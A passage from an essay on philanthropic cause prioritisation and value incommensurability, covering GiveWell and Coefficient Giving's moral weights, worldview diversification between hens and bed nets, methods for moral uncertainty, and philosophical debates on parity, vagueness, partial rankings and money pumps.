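When IDinsight repeated the exercise in Kenya in 2025, roughly a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers would make them give up saving one more child, according to its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. Either they rejected the premise or they put a child's life ahead of any amount of income, and many cited moral duty. No finite weight, including 134, can represent the second position. If a quarter of the answers are infinite, they still have a median but no finite average.

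The choice of weights can decide whether a charity gets funded. GiveWell (2026) compares programmes with a benchmark of about 0.003 units of value per dollar, which represents giving cash to people in poverty. Since May 2026 it has funded programmes that do at least six times as well. GiveWell reports that bed nets save a life for $5,500. If all the lives saved are those of children aged one to four, who have a weight of 127, and only prevented deaths are counted, nets do 127 ÷ 5,500 ÷ 0.003, or about 7.7 times as well as the benchmark. With the early 2019 weight of 48, they would do only 2.9 times as well, far below the threshold.

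GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory, the product of "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". A speaker on its podcast, in *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, doubted that the organisation was better placed than others to answer such philosophical questions. A grantmaker still has to answer them, however.

The two organisations' values are close. GiveWell counts a year of healthy life lost to disability as 2.3 doublings of consumption, or about $CG 80,000, so Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health. They differ more in their estimates of what grants achieve. In 2025 staff from both organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's figures for GiveWell's grants were only 1.11 times GiveWell's own, but its figures for its own grants, which include riskier bets on research and policy, were about three times GiveWell's.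 Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) uses a "fudge factor" of 1.6 to convert between the two, up from 1.18. Together with a new estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, this made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, although the charities' work had not changed.

### Why hens have their own budget

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) separates the framework for health and income from the funder's work on farm animals and global catastrophic risks. The reason goes back to a calculation by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he compared bed nets, which GiveWell then thought could save a year of life for about $100, with campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He estimated that a dollar spent on these campaigns spared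 more than 200 hens from cages. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, that dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years.

If a hen-year counts for as much as a human year, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year counts for 100 hen-years, they still did 100 times as much, and if hens don't count, they did no good at all. The two uses of money do about equal good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, which would be quite a coincidence. A funder that used one unit for both would therefore probably give everything to one of them.

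Karnofsky's alternative was to put substantial money behind each of several "worldviews". A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and it can mix facts, values and attitudes to evidence. One person might leave hens out because they think people have special duties to other people, and another because they distrust any calculation that relies on guesses about what hens feel. Research on welfare ranges might persuade the second person but has little bearing on the first person's reason.

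Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder argues that there is plausibly no shared scale for comparing them, though it acknowledges that this is controversial. It therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula.

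In 2018 Open Philanthropy roughly estimated that at least half of the available money would probably go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Staff might fill in their own values for the key parameters and discuss the differences, much as GiveWell's staff had, but the donors would make the final decision. Each budget would have its own standard for grants.

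The sums have since grown. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving that year. The following July it raised the sum to $1 billion. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further $3.5 billion, of which $2 billion is for malaria. The main reasons were that Good Ventures wants to spend faster and that the staff expect much more money from other donors later. The staff are also rapidly expanding their work on advanced AI, so the larger sums for malaria don't show that they have lost confidence in the other worldviews.

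Otis Reid and Alexander Berger, who wrote the December 2025 announcement together, disagreed about what belongs in the system they run. Berger saw some extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured whatever was good about those grants.

### Sixty per cent confidence in one view

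Philosophers have proposed several ways to act when unsure which moral view is right. The most direct is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it. One multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each view by one's confidence in that view, adds up its results, and picks the option with the highest total. This method applies expected utility theory to moral views instead of states of the world.

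Suppose a fund has $100 million. Its managers have 60% confidence in a human-centred view, on which a healthy human year is worth 100,000 better hen-years, and 40% confidence in an animal-inclusive view, on which a healthy human year is worth 100. Each $1 million buys 10,000 healthy human years if spent on bed nets, or 5 million better hen-years if spent on reforms for hens. For simplicity, suppose also that returns don't diminish as spending grows.

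| Value of $1 million | Nets | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| **Counted in human years** | | |
| Human-centred view (60%) | 10,000 | 50 |
| Animal-inclusive view (40%) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected value | 10,000 | 20,030 |
| **Counted in hen-years** | | |
| Human-centred view (60%) | 1 billion | 5 million |
| Animal-inclusive view (40%) | 1 million | 5 million |
| Expected value | 600.4 million | 5 million |

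Measured in human years, hens are twice as good a use of money as nets and should get all $100 million, but measured in hen-years, nets are 120 times as good and should get all of it. Both halves of the table describe the same two views. In either unit, nets are 200 times as good as hens on the human-centred view, and hens are five times as good as nets on the animal-inclusive view.

The first half assumes that a human year matters equally on both views and that they differ about hens, while the second half assumes that a hen-year matters equally on both and that they differ about humans. Open Philanthropy described this problem in 2018 and found the first method more intuitive, because there seems to be more value at stake in the world on the animal-inclusive view, but it had no clear principle for choosing between the methods. This is the same problem as Harsanyi's missing weights, but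 between moral views instead of patients.

If the managers were unsure only about how much hens feel, they could perhaps use human experience as the fixed point for comparison, since they know it firsthand. That doesn't help when the disagreement is about whether animals' feelings matter as much as people's.

One could also rescale the views so that each has the same amount at stake. William MacAskill and others have defended a version that gives every view's scores the same variance across the options. With only two options, this is the same as scoring the better option on each view 1 and the other 0, so nets score 0.6, hens score 0.4, and all the money goes to nets. As with the zero-one rule for people, a view on which the choice hardly matters gets as much influence as one on which the wrong choice would be a catastrophe. With more than two options, the result also depends on which options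 are included.

In 2009 Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach, called a moral parliament. Each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under plain majority rule, the 60 human-centred delegates would win every vote. Bostrom proposed that the delegates behave as if each option's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, which gives the majority a reason to make concessions. No delegate needs to know how many hen-years equal a human year on another view. But the outcome depends on the rules of negotiation and on what happens if talks fail, so whoever designs the parliament partly decides the result in advance.

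The simplest method is to divide the money by confidence, with $60 million for nets and $40 million for hens. The split is the same in either unit. Bargaining may still serve a worldview better than spending its whole share on the cause it ranks highest, as a 2018 example from Open Philanthropy suggests. The example has a budget of $100 million, campaigns that improve 1,000 hen-years per dollar, and ordinary health charities that improve one human year for $500. If a hen-year counts for 0.5% of a human year, a dollar for hens does as much good as improving five human years, or 2,500 times as much as a dollar for the charities. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. That is two human years per dollar, which is 1,000 times better than the ordinary charities but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a funder that measured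 everything in human years would turn it down.

With separate budgets, the health team would take $1 million from its ordinary charities, giving up 2,000 human years to gain 2 million. If the health team had already spent its budget, the animal team could lend it the money and ask for $10 million back later. To repay the loan, the health team would give up 20,000 human years at the ordinary rate, 1% of what it had gained, and the animal team would have ten times as much to spend on hens as it had lent. Neither team would have to accept the other's values, but they would have to trust each other to pay, which is easier when both work for the same donor.

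### What separate budgets give up

The 60–40 split does less good than it could on either view in the table. Moving the $60 million from nets to hens would gain the equivalent of 2.4 million human years on the animal-inclusive view, while moving the $40 million from hens to nets would gain about 398,000 on the human-centred view. Only someone who thinks a human year is worth exactly 500 hen-years would see no loss. Coefficient Giving concedes that "we will fail to maximize impact by any single standard", but considers this acceptable given how deep the uncertainty is.

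Losses that everyone involved would want to avoid are harder to excuse. Suppose $1 million of vaccine research in the catastrophic-risk budget would save 15,000 healthy years among people alive today, apart from its value to future generations, while the last $1 million in the health budget saves 10,000. The health team should want to give that last $1 million to the risk team, which would be glad to have it. Strictly separate budgets would prevent the transfer. The teams could bargain for it, but only if somebody on the health team looks at what the risk team is doing.

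Critics also object to particular allocations. Dalva, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that Coefficient Giving's decision to give more to GiveWell is bad under a wide range of beliefs about other issues, such as AI. A defender of worldview diversification can reply that the health budget exists for people who don't share those beliefs. The same reply could defend almost any allocation, so it is hard to tell when a budget is too large.

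Karnofsky also gave a defence of dividing the money that doesn't depend on values being incommensurable. His rough guess was that in a field as small as farm animal welfare, ten times the money would do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Dividing the money equally yields 14 units, while giving it all to the best yields 10. If returns diminish at that rate for budgets of every size, the ideal plan would give just over half to the best worldview and yield nearly 16. But if the best were 1,000 times as good as the others, it would get more than 99.9% of the money. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of that size would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The argument therefore supports spreading money among causes of roughly similar value, but it can't justify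 the split between hens and nets to anyone who believes his figures of 100 or 10,000 to one. It also requires comparing units of good across worldviews, which Karnofsky doubted was always possible.

In his other defence, he imagines that people with different values might agree, before they know which of them will be rich, to share any fortune among everyone's causes. On the same guess about returns, the rich person who gives up nine tenths of the money still achieves half as much, by their own values, as they would have by keeping it all, and the others achieve far more than they could have alone. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

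I think this is the better of the two arguments, because it is about what would be fair to the people who disagree. It is less helpful for deciding whom to include. None of the four worldviews is defined by giving priority to extreme suffering, so someone who holds that view would have to hope that the health and animal teams happen to fund what they care about. Adding a fifth budget would help them but leave less money for the other four, and adding a sixth would have the same drawback.

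Besides fairness, risk is a reason to avoid betting everything on one view. *The train to crazy town* suggests that maximising expected choiceworthiness may suit ideal agents but is too risky for the rest of us, because it can lead to going "all in" on a single option. In the 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky raised a similar worry about effective altruism as a whole. He argued that maximising something means being willing to sacrifice everything else for it, which is dangerous unless one is very sure it is the right thing to maximise. Effective altruists disagree about what they are trying to maximise, but he thought most of them avoid the worst results because they are moderate in practice and keep to ordinary standards of decency.

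A committed maximiser could answer that honesty and moderation produce better results in the long run, so a properly calculated plan would already include them. Karnofsky argues that the calculation may be wrong in ways its author can't see. If the fund's managers put the wrong number on a hen-year and follow it fully, they will give the whole $100 million to the wrong cause. The 60–40 split limits the misdirected money to $60 million, but it guarantees that at least $40 million goes to whichever cause is worse.

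## What the cases have in common, and whether a plan needs a complete ranking

In each of the eight cases, people disagreed about at least one step that their data didn't settle.

| Measure | Disputed step | What more data could do |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | How much one person's unit counts against another's | Narrow the range, but probably not to one figure |
| Oregon's list | Whether many small benefits can outweigh a life | Correct the costs and health gains, but not answer this |
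| DALY | How much priority extreme suffering should have | Show how long people spend in it, but not its priority |
| WELLBY | Where the neutral point lies and how bad death is | Correct for how people use the scale, but settle neither |
| Hours of pain in animals | How much worse excruciating pain is, and how much a shrimp can feel | Perhaps settle both, if anyone finds a way to observe feelings |
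| Population rules | Which of several plausible conditions to give up | Nothing |
| Successor to GDP | How to weigh income, health and equality | Fill gaps in the indicators, but not choose the weights |
| Coefficient Giving's budgets | How to compare good done under different worldviews | Persuade people who doubt that hens feel much, but not those who put humans first |

Evidence made the most difference in the therapy case, where the Happier Lives Institute lowered its estimate for StrongMinds until it matched GiveWell's. The comparison with bed nets was still unresolved, because it also depends on the neutral point.

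With animals, there may well be a fact about how bad a shrimp's worst hour is, but nobody knows how to observe it. The problem in population ethics is a conflict between convictions that one person can hold at the same time, not a missing fact. The UN's experts and Coefficient Giving's staff had the more familiar problem that different people want different things. Publishing several indices or keeping separate budgets can be a fair response to that problem, but it doesn't help someone with contradictory convictions decide which one to drop.

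### A missing unit and a missing comparison

Some of these disputes are only about a common unit. The Welfare Footprint Institute has no unit that covers all four intensities of pain, but its figures clearly show that chronic hunger is worse for a bird than lameness. Nebel's two-column method ranks every pair of populations, although no single number can reproduce that ranking.

Lexical priority is also compatible with a complete ranking. The philosopher James Griffin counted it as a form of incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both values might still be measurable on a cardinal scale.

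The claim that some pairs have no ranking at all is stronger than the claim that they have no common unit. The best-known argument for the stronger claim starts from very small changes.

### One more patient

Suppose a fund can pay for either therapy for 100 people with depression or morphine for 300 people dying in pain. Its staff have studied both programmes carefully and judge that neither is better. It is tempting to conclude that the two are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, examines what she calls the small-improvement argument, which suggests otherwise:

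1. Neither therapy for 100 people nor morphine for 300 is better than the other.
2. Therapy for 101 people is better than therapy for 100.
3. Therapy for 101 people is not better than morphine for 300.
4. If the original programmes were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so therapy for 101 people would be better than the morphine.
5. The original programmes are therefore not equally good.

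If this is right, none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them. In the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz trace the current debate to Joseph Raz, who turned the argument into a test. On Raz's view, two options are incomparable if neither is better and one could improve without becoming better than the other. Other philosophers accept that such cases are common but explain them differently.

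The simplest explanation is that one programme is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the staff can't tell which. People should expect to make mistakes when they compare very different things, and someone who is unsure whether 100 courses of therapy do more good than the morphine will probably be unsure about 101 as well. Some philosophers add an argument from language. They hold that for any comparative, such as "heavier" or "better", one of any two things must be at least as heavy, or at least as good, as the other.

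Chang replies with the case of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She seems to have nothing left to find out, since she knows all the relevant facts and is the authority on what tastes better to her.

A defender of hidden answers could accept that there is none in the coffee case but maintain that there are answers in cases where nobody has that authority. This is fairly convincing for pain, since there may be a fact about which of two patients suffered more even if neither can tell us. It is harder to believe there is an undiscovered fact that a course of therapy does exactly 2.97 times as much good as giving morphine to a dying patient.

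Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on a judgment about any particular pair. In it, a legal career starts out paying so badly that it is worse than a career in philosophy, and its salary rises until it is better. If a single dollar can't take the legal career from worse to better, there must be some salary at which it is neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would take it from worse to better.

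### Vagueness

Chang's argument about salaries resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Most philosophers attribute the puzzle to the vagueness of "heap", and John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome relies on a standard account of vagueness, in which a statement containing a vague word is definitely true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making that word precise. If therapy is better under some precise meanings of "better" and morphine is better under others, neither is definitely better. Adding one patient may change the verdict under only a few of those meanings.

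This explanation is economical, because "better" is surely vague to some extent, so vagueness will produce some cases like this whatever else is true. It also explains why therapy seems to come gradually closer to being better as the number of patients rises, since therapy is better on more and more of the precise versions of "better". If it were simply false that either programme was better, 100 courses of therapy would apparently compare with the morphine in the same way as 105.

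Broome once argued, more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of failure. His argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if x is definitely not better than y, but y is not definitely no better than x, then y is definitely better. He has since accepted that the principle has exceptions. One comes from Luke Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is a borderline case. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely a better destination for Elson than Ireland, but that could be true only if France were definitely large.

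Chang's main objection is that an arbitrary choice can settle a borderline case but not a hard comparison. If Jack and Jill each have to sort a balding man into "bald" or "not bald", they can flip coins and put him in different piles without really disagreeing. If they flip coins about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, the question is still open afterwards. The same seems true of whether therapy is better than morphine. A fund could define "better" precisely, so that therapy ranks above morphine, but it would still have to ask why it should care about that definition.

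A defender of vagueness could reply that moral words are always open to argument, even in borderline cases. Chang answers that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which its defenders would have to explain.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that such options can't be compared. He supports this with cases in which comparing itself seems to be a mistake. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month would probably be indignant, but not because they had worked out that their spouse's company was worth more than the money. Raz thinks refusing to compare the two is part of having such a relationship. Some of the Kenyan respondents who would not trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers may have felt something similar.

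Two things can be comparable, though, even if they are valuable in different ways. Chang imagines a very bad sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, although one wrote music and the other carved stone. Likewise, morphine for 300 dying people clearly does more good than therapy for one mildly depressed person. Anyone who thinks that therapy for 100 people is incomparable with the morphine has to explain why the comparison fails when it works for one person's therapy.

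Chang uses the same sculptor to argue for a fourth relation, which she calls parity. She imagines improving Talentlessi in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If a tiny change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart remains comparable with the sculptor at every step, including the last. But Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they weren't equally creative. Chang concludes that they are comparable in some other way, and so are "on a par".

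In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Henrik Andersson objects that the premise about tiny changes may beg the question, because someone who believes in incomparability will think it has to begin somewhere. Chang restricts the premise to cases where people can trade one respect off against another. Her example of a case outside the restriction is an economist who denies that one person's welfare can be weighed against another's and relies only on Pareto improvements. For that economist, an outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10, but raising the 9 in the second outcome, so that both people have 10, makes it better than the first. Critics of measures of suffering often doubt that one person's pain can be weighed against another's, so they have no reason to accept Chang's premise in the cases that matter most to them.

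If hidden answers exist, the fund can act on its best guess while research continues. If one of the other three explanations is right, some hard cases will remain whatever the research finds, and the fund needs a way to plan that allows for them.

### Ranking only where the weights agree

Sen's partial rankings offer one way to plan without a complete ranking. They keep only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable set of weights, and they work whether the weights are vague, disputed or merely unknown.

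Programmes A, B and C from the first section show how much such a ranking can do. A lowers 1,000 people's suffering from 10 to 9, B lowers 12 people's from 90 to 30, and C lowers the worst-off person's from 100 to 60. A fourth programme, D, helps only ten of the twelve people B would help, and helps each of them less, lowering their suffering to 40 instead of 30.

A measure can give severe suffering extra weight by raising each person's score to a power before adding the scores, then rescaling so that the worst possible suffering stays at 100. With a power of 1, every point counts the same. With a power of 2, a point near 90 counts nine times as much as a point near 10, and with a power of 3 it counts 81 times as much.

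| Reduction in weighted suffering | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 190 | 27 |
| B | 720 | 864 | 842 |
| C | 40 | 64 | 78 |
| D | 500 | 650 | 665 |

Suppose every power from 1 to 3 is reasonable. Then B is better than D, and D is better than C, at every power in that range. A can't be ranked against any of them, because it comes first with a power of 1 and last with a power of 3. That leaves three of the six pairs unranked, but the planner can rule out C and D without deciding how much severity matters, because both are worse than B.

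D and B also have the structure of the small-improvement argument. B is better than D by more than a small amount, but neither is better or worse than A.

But the verdicts depend on the range of weights allowed. Someone who rules out powers below about 1.2 can rank B first outright. Very high powers come close to the rule that gives priority to the worst-off, and C overtakes B at a power of about 24. If every power from 1 upwards is allowed, the only remaining verdict is that B is better than D. Few people could say exactly where the range of reasonable weights ends, so it is also unclear exactly which verdicts belong in the partial ranking. Reporting a partial ranking is still more honest than picking a power of 2 and reporting that B is 4.5 times as good as A.

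### Choosing when nothing is best

A planner who makes a single decision doesn't need a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Sen distinguishes between choosing an option at least as good as every other and choosing an option that no other beats. The two rules agree when the ranking is complete. An incomplete ranking may have no option at least as good as all the others, but if it has finitely many options and no cycles, at least one option is unbeaten. Here the planner may choose either A or B.

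Chang would object if A and B were incomparable, because she thinks a choice is justified only when some positive relation, such as parity, holds between the options. But the planner has to act, and refusing to choose would help nobody. Philosophers traditionally illustrate this with Buridan's ass, which starved because it had no reason to prefer one of two identical piles of hay.

Difficulties arise when one decision follows another. Suppose a fund plans to pay for B. In January a partner offers to run A instead, and the fund accepts because A is not worse than B. In February B is no longer available, but another partner offers to run D instead of A. The fund accepts again because D is not worse than A. It has followed the rule both times but ended up with D, which is worse than B.

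On Broome's account, the fund definitely made a mistake, though there may be no answer to which swap it was. With a power of 1, the first swap gains 280 points and the second loses 500. With a power of 2, the first loses 674 and the second gains 460. On every weight in the range, at least one swap makes things worse, because A can't be better than B and also worse than D. But if the programmes are incomparable in Raz's sense, either swap is hard to fault, even though the fund would have done better to make neither.

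The losses can add up. Suppose the fund replaces therapy for 100 people with morphine for 300, then switches to therapy for 99, then to morphine for 297, and so on. If nobody can rank the two programmes in each swap, the rule permits every swap. After a hundred swaps, the fund is paying for therapy for only 50 people.

### The money pump

Worse still, the fund in the first example would presumably pay a small fee to get from D back to B, leaving it where it began but with less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness.

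The classic victim of a money pump has cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Starting with x, this person wants to trade it for z, then trade z for y, and finally pay to get x back. The fund is less vulnerable because its ranking permits the first two trades but doesn't require them, so it could refuse them.

*Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless offers what it calls a compelling argument for completeness, and discusses two common replies to money pumps in general. One is that a rational person can see the pump coming and avoid it. The other, known as resolute choice, is that they can make a plan and stick to it even when a later offer looks acceptable on its own. Gustafsson has a chapter arguing against this second reply. Broome also doubts that a past choice between unranked options always constrains the next one, since people may reconsider and regret what they chose.

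*There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions about rational choice. It argues that the argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley similarly argues that someone who can't rank two options, such as a diving holiday and a safari, can still choose rationally over time.

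As a safeguard, the fund should refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down, but only when its current programme and the one on offer are unranked. If it has given up B for C, and C and D are unranked, it would refuse D. An example of Broome's suggests why the rule needs this limit. Suppose the fund had mistakenly given up B for C and is then offered D, which is better than C but worse than B. The fund should take D, because D improves on what it has.

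With that exception, the rule has little downside, and it prevents both the swap to D and the slide from 100 patients to 50. However, it requires the fund to remember what it has turned down, which is easy for one person making two decisions in two months but harder for an organisation whose staff change and whose teams don't follow one another's grants.

Commitment can have a similar effect. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can give themselves a new reason to favour one by committing to it. A fund that has trained nurses and built up a supply of morphine also has ordinary reasons not to switch to therapy the following year. But such reasons arise only after the first choice, so they don't help the fund make it.

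### An extra patient whose treatment is unknown

Gaps in a ranking cause another problem when the planner doesn't know what each option will lead to. The problem comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it with two closed boxes, one containing a voucher for a skiing holiday and the other a voucher for a beach holiday. A fair coin toss determined which voucher is in which box, and someone has added $20 to one of the boxes. The person choosing can't rank the two holidays, and adding $20 to either one wouldn't change that.

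Suppose a fund has to choose between two charities, North and South. A coin toss will decide which provides therapy and which provides morphine. Whichever treatment North provides, it can treat one more patient than South could with the same treatment.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| North | Therapy for 101 | Morphine for 301 |
| South | Morphine for 300 | Therapy for 100 |

North has better prospects than South, because each charity has an even chance of providing either treatment and North would treat one more person. But North's result will not be better than South's, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The fund knows this in advance, so it is unclear why it should have to prefer North.

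Doody shows that this is a conflict between four principles, each of which looks reasonable:

- Two options are equally good if they offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- An option that has a better outcome however the coin lands is better.
- Anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other.
- If an option's outcome is never worse than another's, however the coin lands, nobody is required to prefer the other.

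The first principle implies that North without its extra patient would be exactly as good as South. The second implies that North is better with the extra patient than without, so the third implies that North with the extra patient is better than South. But South's outcome is never worse than North's, so the fourth implies that the fund doesn't have to prefer North.

Hare would choose North because every reason to choose South applies equally to North, and the extra patient is a further reason to choose North. Philosophers who disagree think the choice depends on how the actual results compare, and the fund knows that neither result will be better than the other.

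Someone who uses Sen's partial rankings has to choose how to look for agreement among the sets of weights. If the fund applies each set of weights to the charities' chances, North is better under every set. If it first looks for agreement about the results of heads and then about the results of tails, it finds none.

The case for North is stronger for a planner who makes many such choices. Over 10,000 independent coin tosses, always choosing the charity with the extra patient helps 10,000 more people, while the number of therapy programmes would typically differ by only about 100 from the number under the other charities. The number of extra patients grows in proportion to the number of choices, but the typical difference in the mix grows only with the square root of the number of choices. With enough choices, the extra patients will almost certainly outweigh the difference in the mix, on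 any reasonable view of how much the mix matters.

Eckersley argues that some machines should have gaps in their rankings too. His examples include medical decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, and he extends the point to bureaucracies that follow rules rigidly. Since every complete ranking of populations violates some strong moral conviction, he thinks systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a fixed objective. Training them on human judgements wouldn't solve the problem if the result was still a complete ranking. Eckersley would let a system leave some outcomes unranked, or have it record, say, 70% confidence that one outcome is better than another. He acknowledges that the largest difficulty with unranked outcomes is that the system still has to act. His suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person, but none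 seems ideal to him. Doing nothing can be as harmful as any other choice, and a series of random choices can lead from B to D. Asking a person is probably the best of the three, but that person may not be able to rank the outcomes either.
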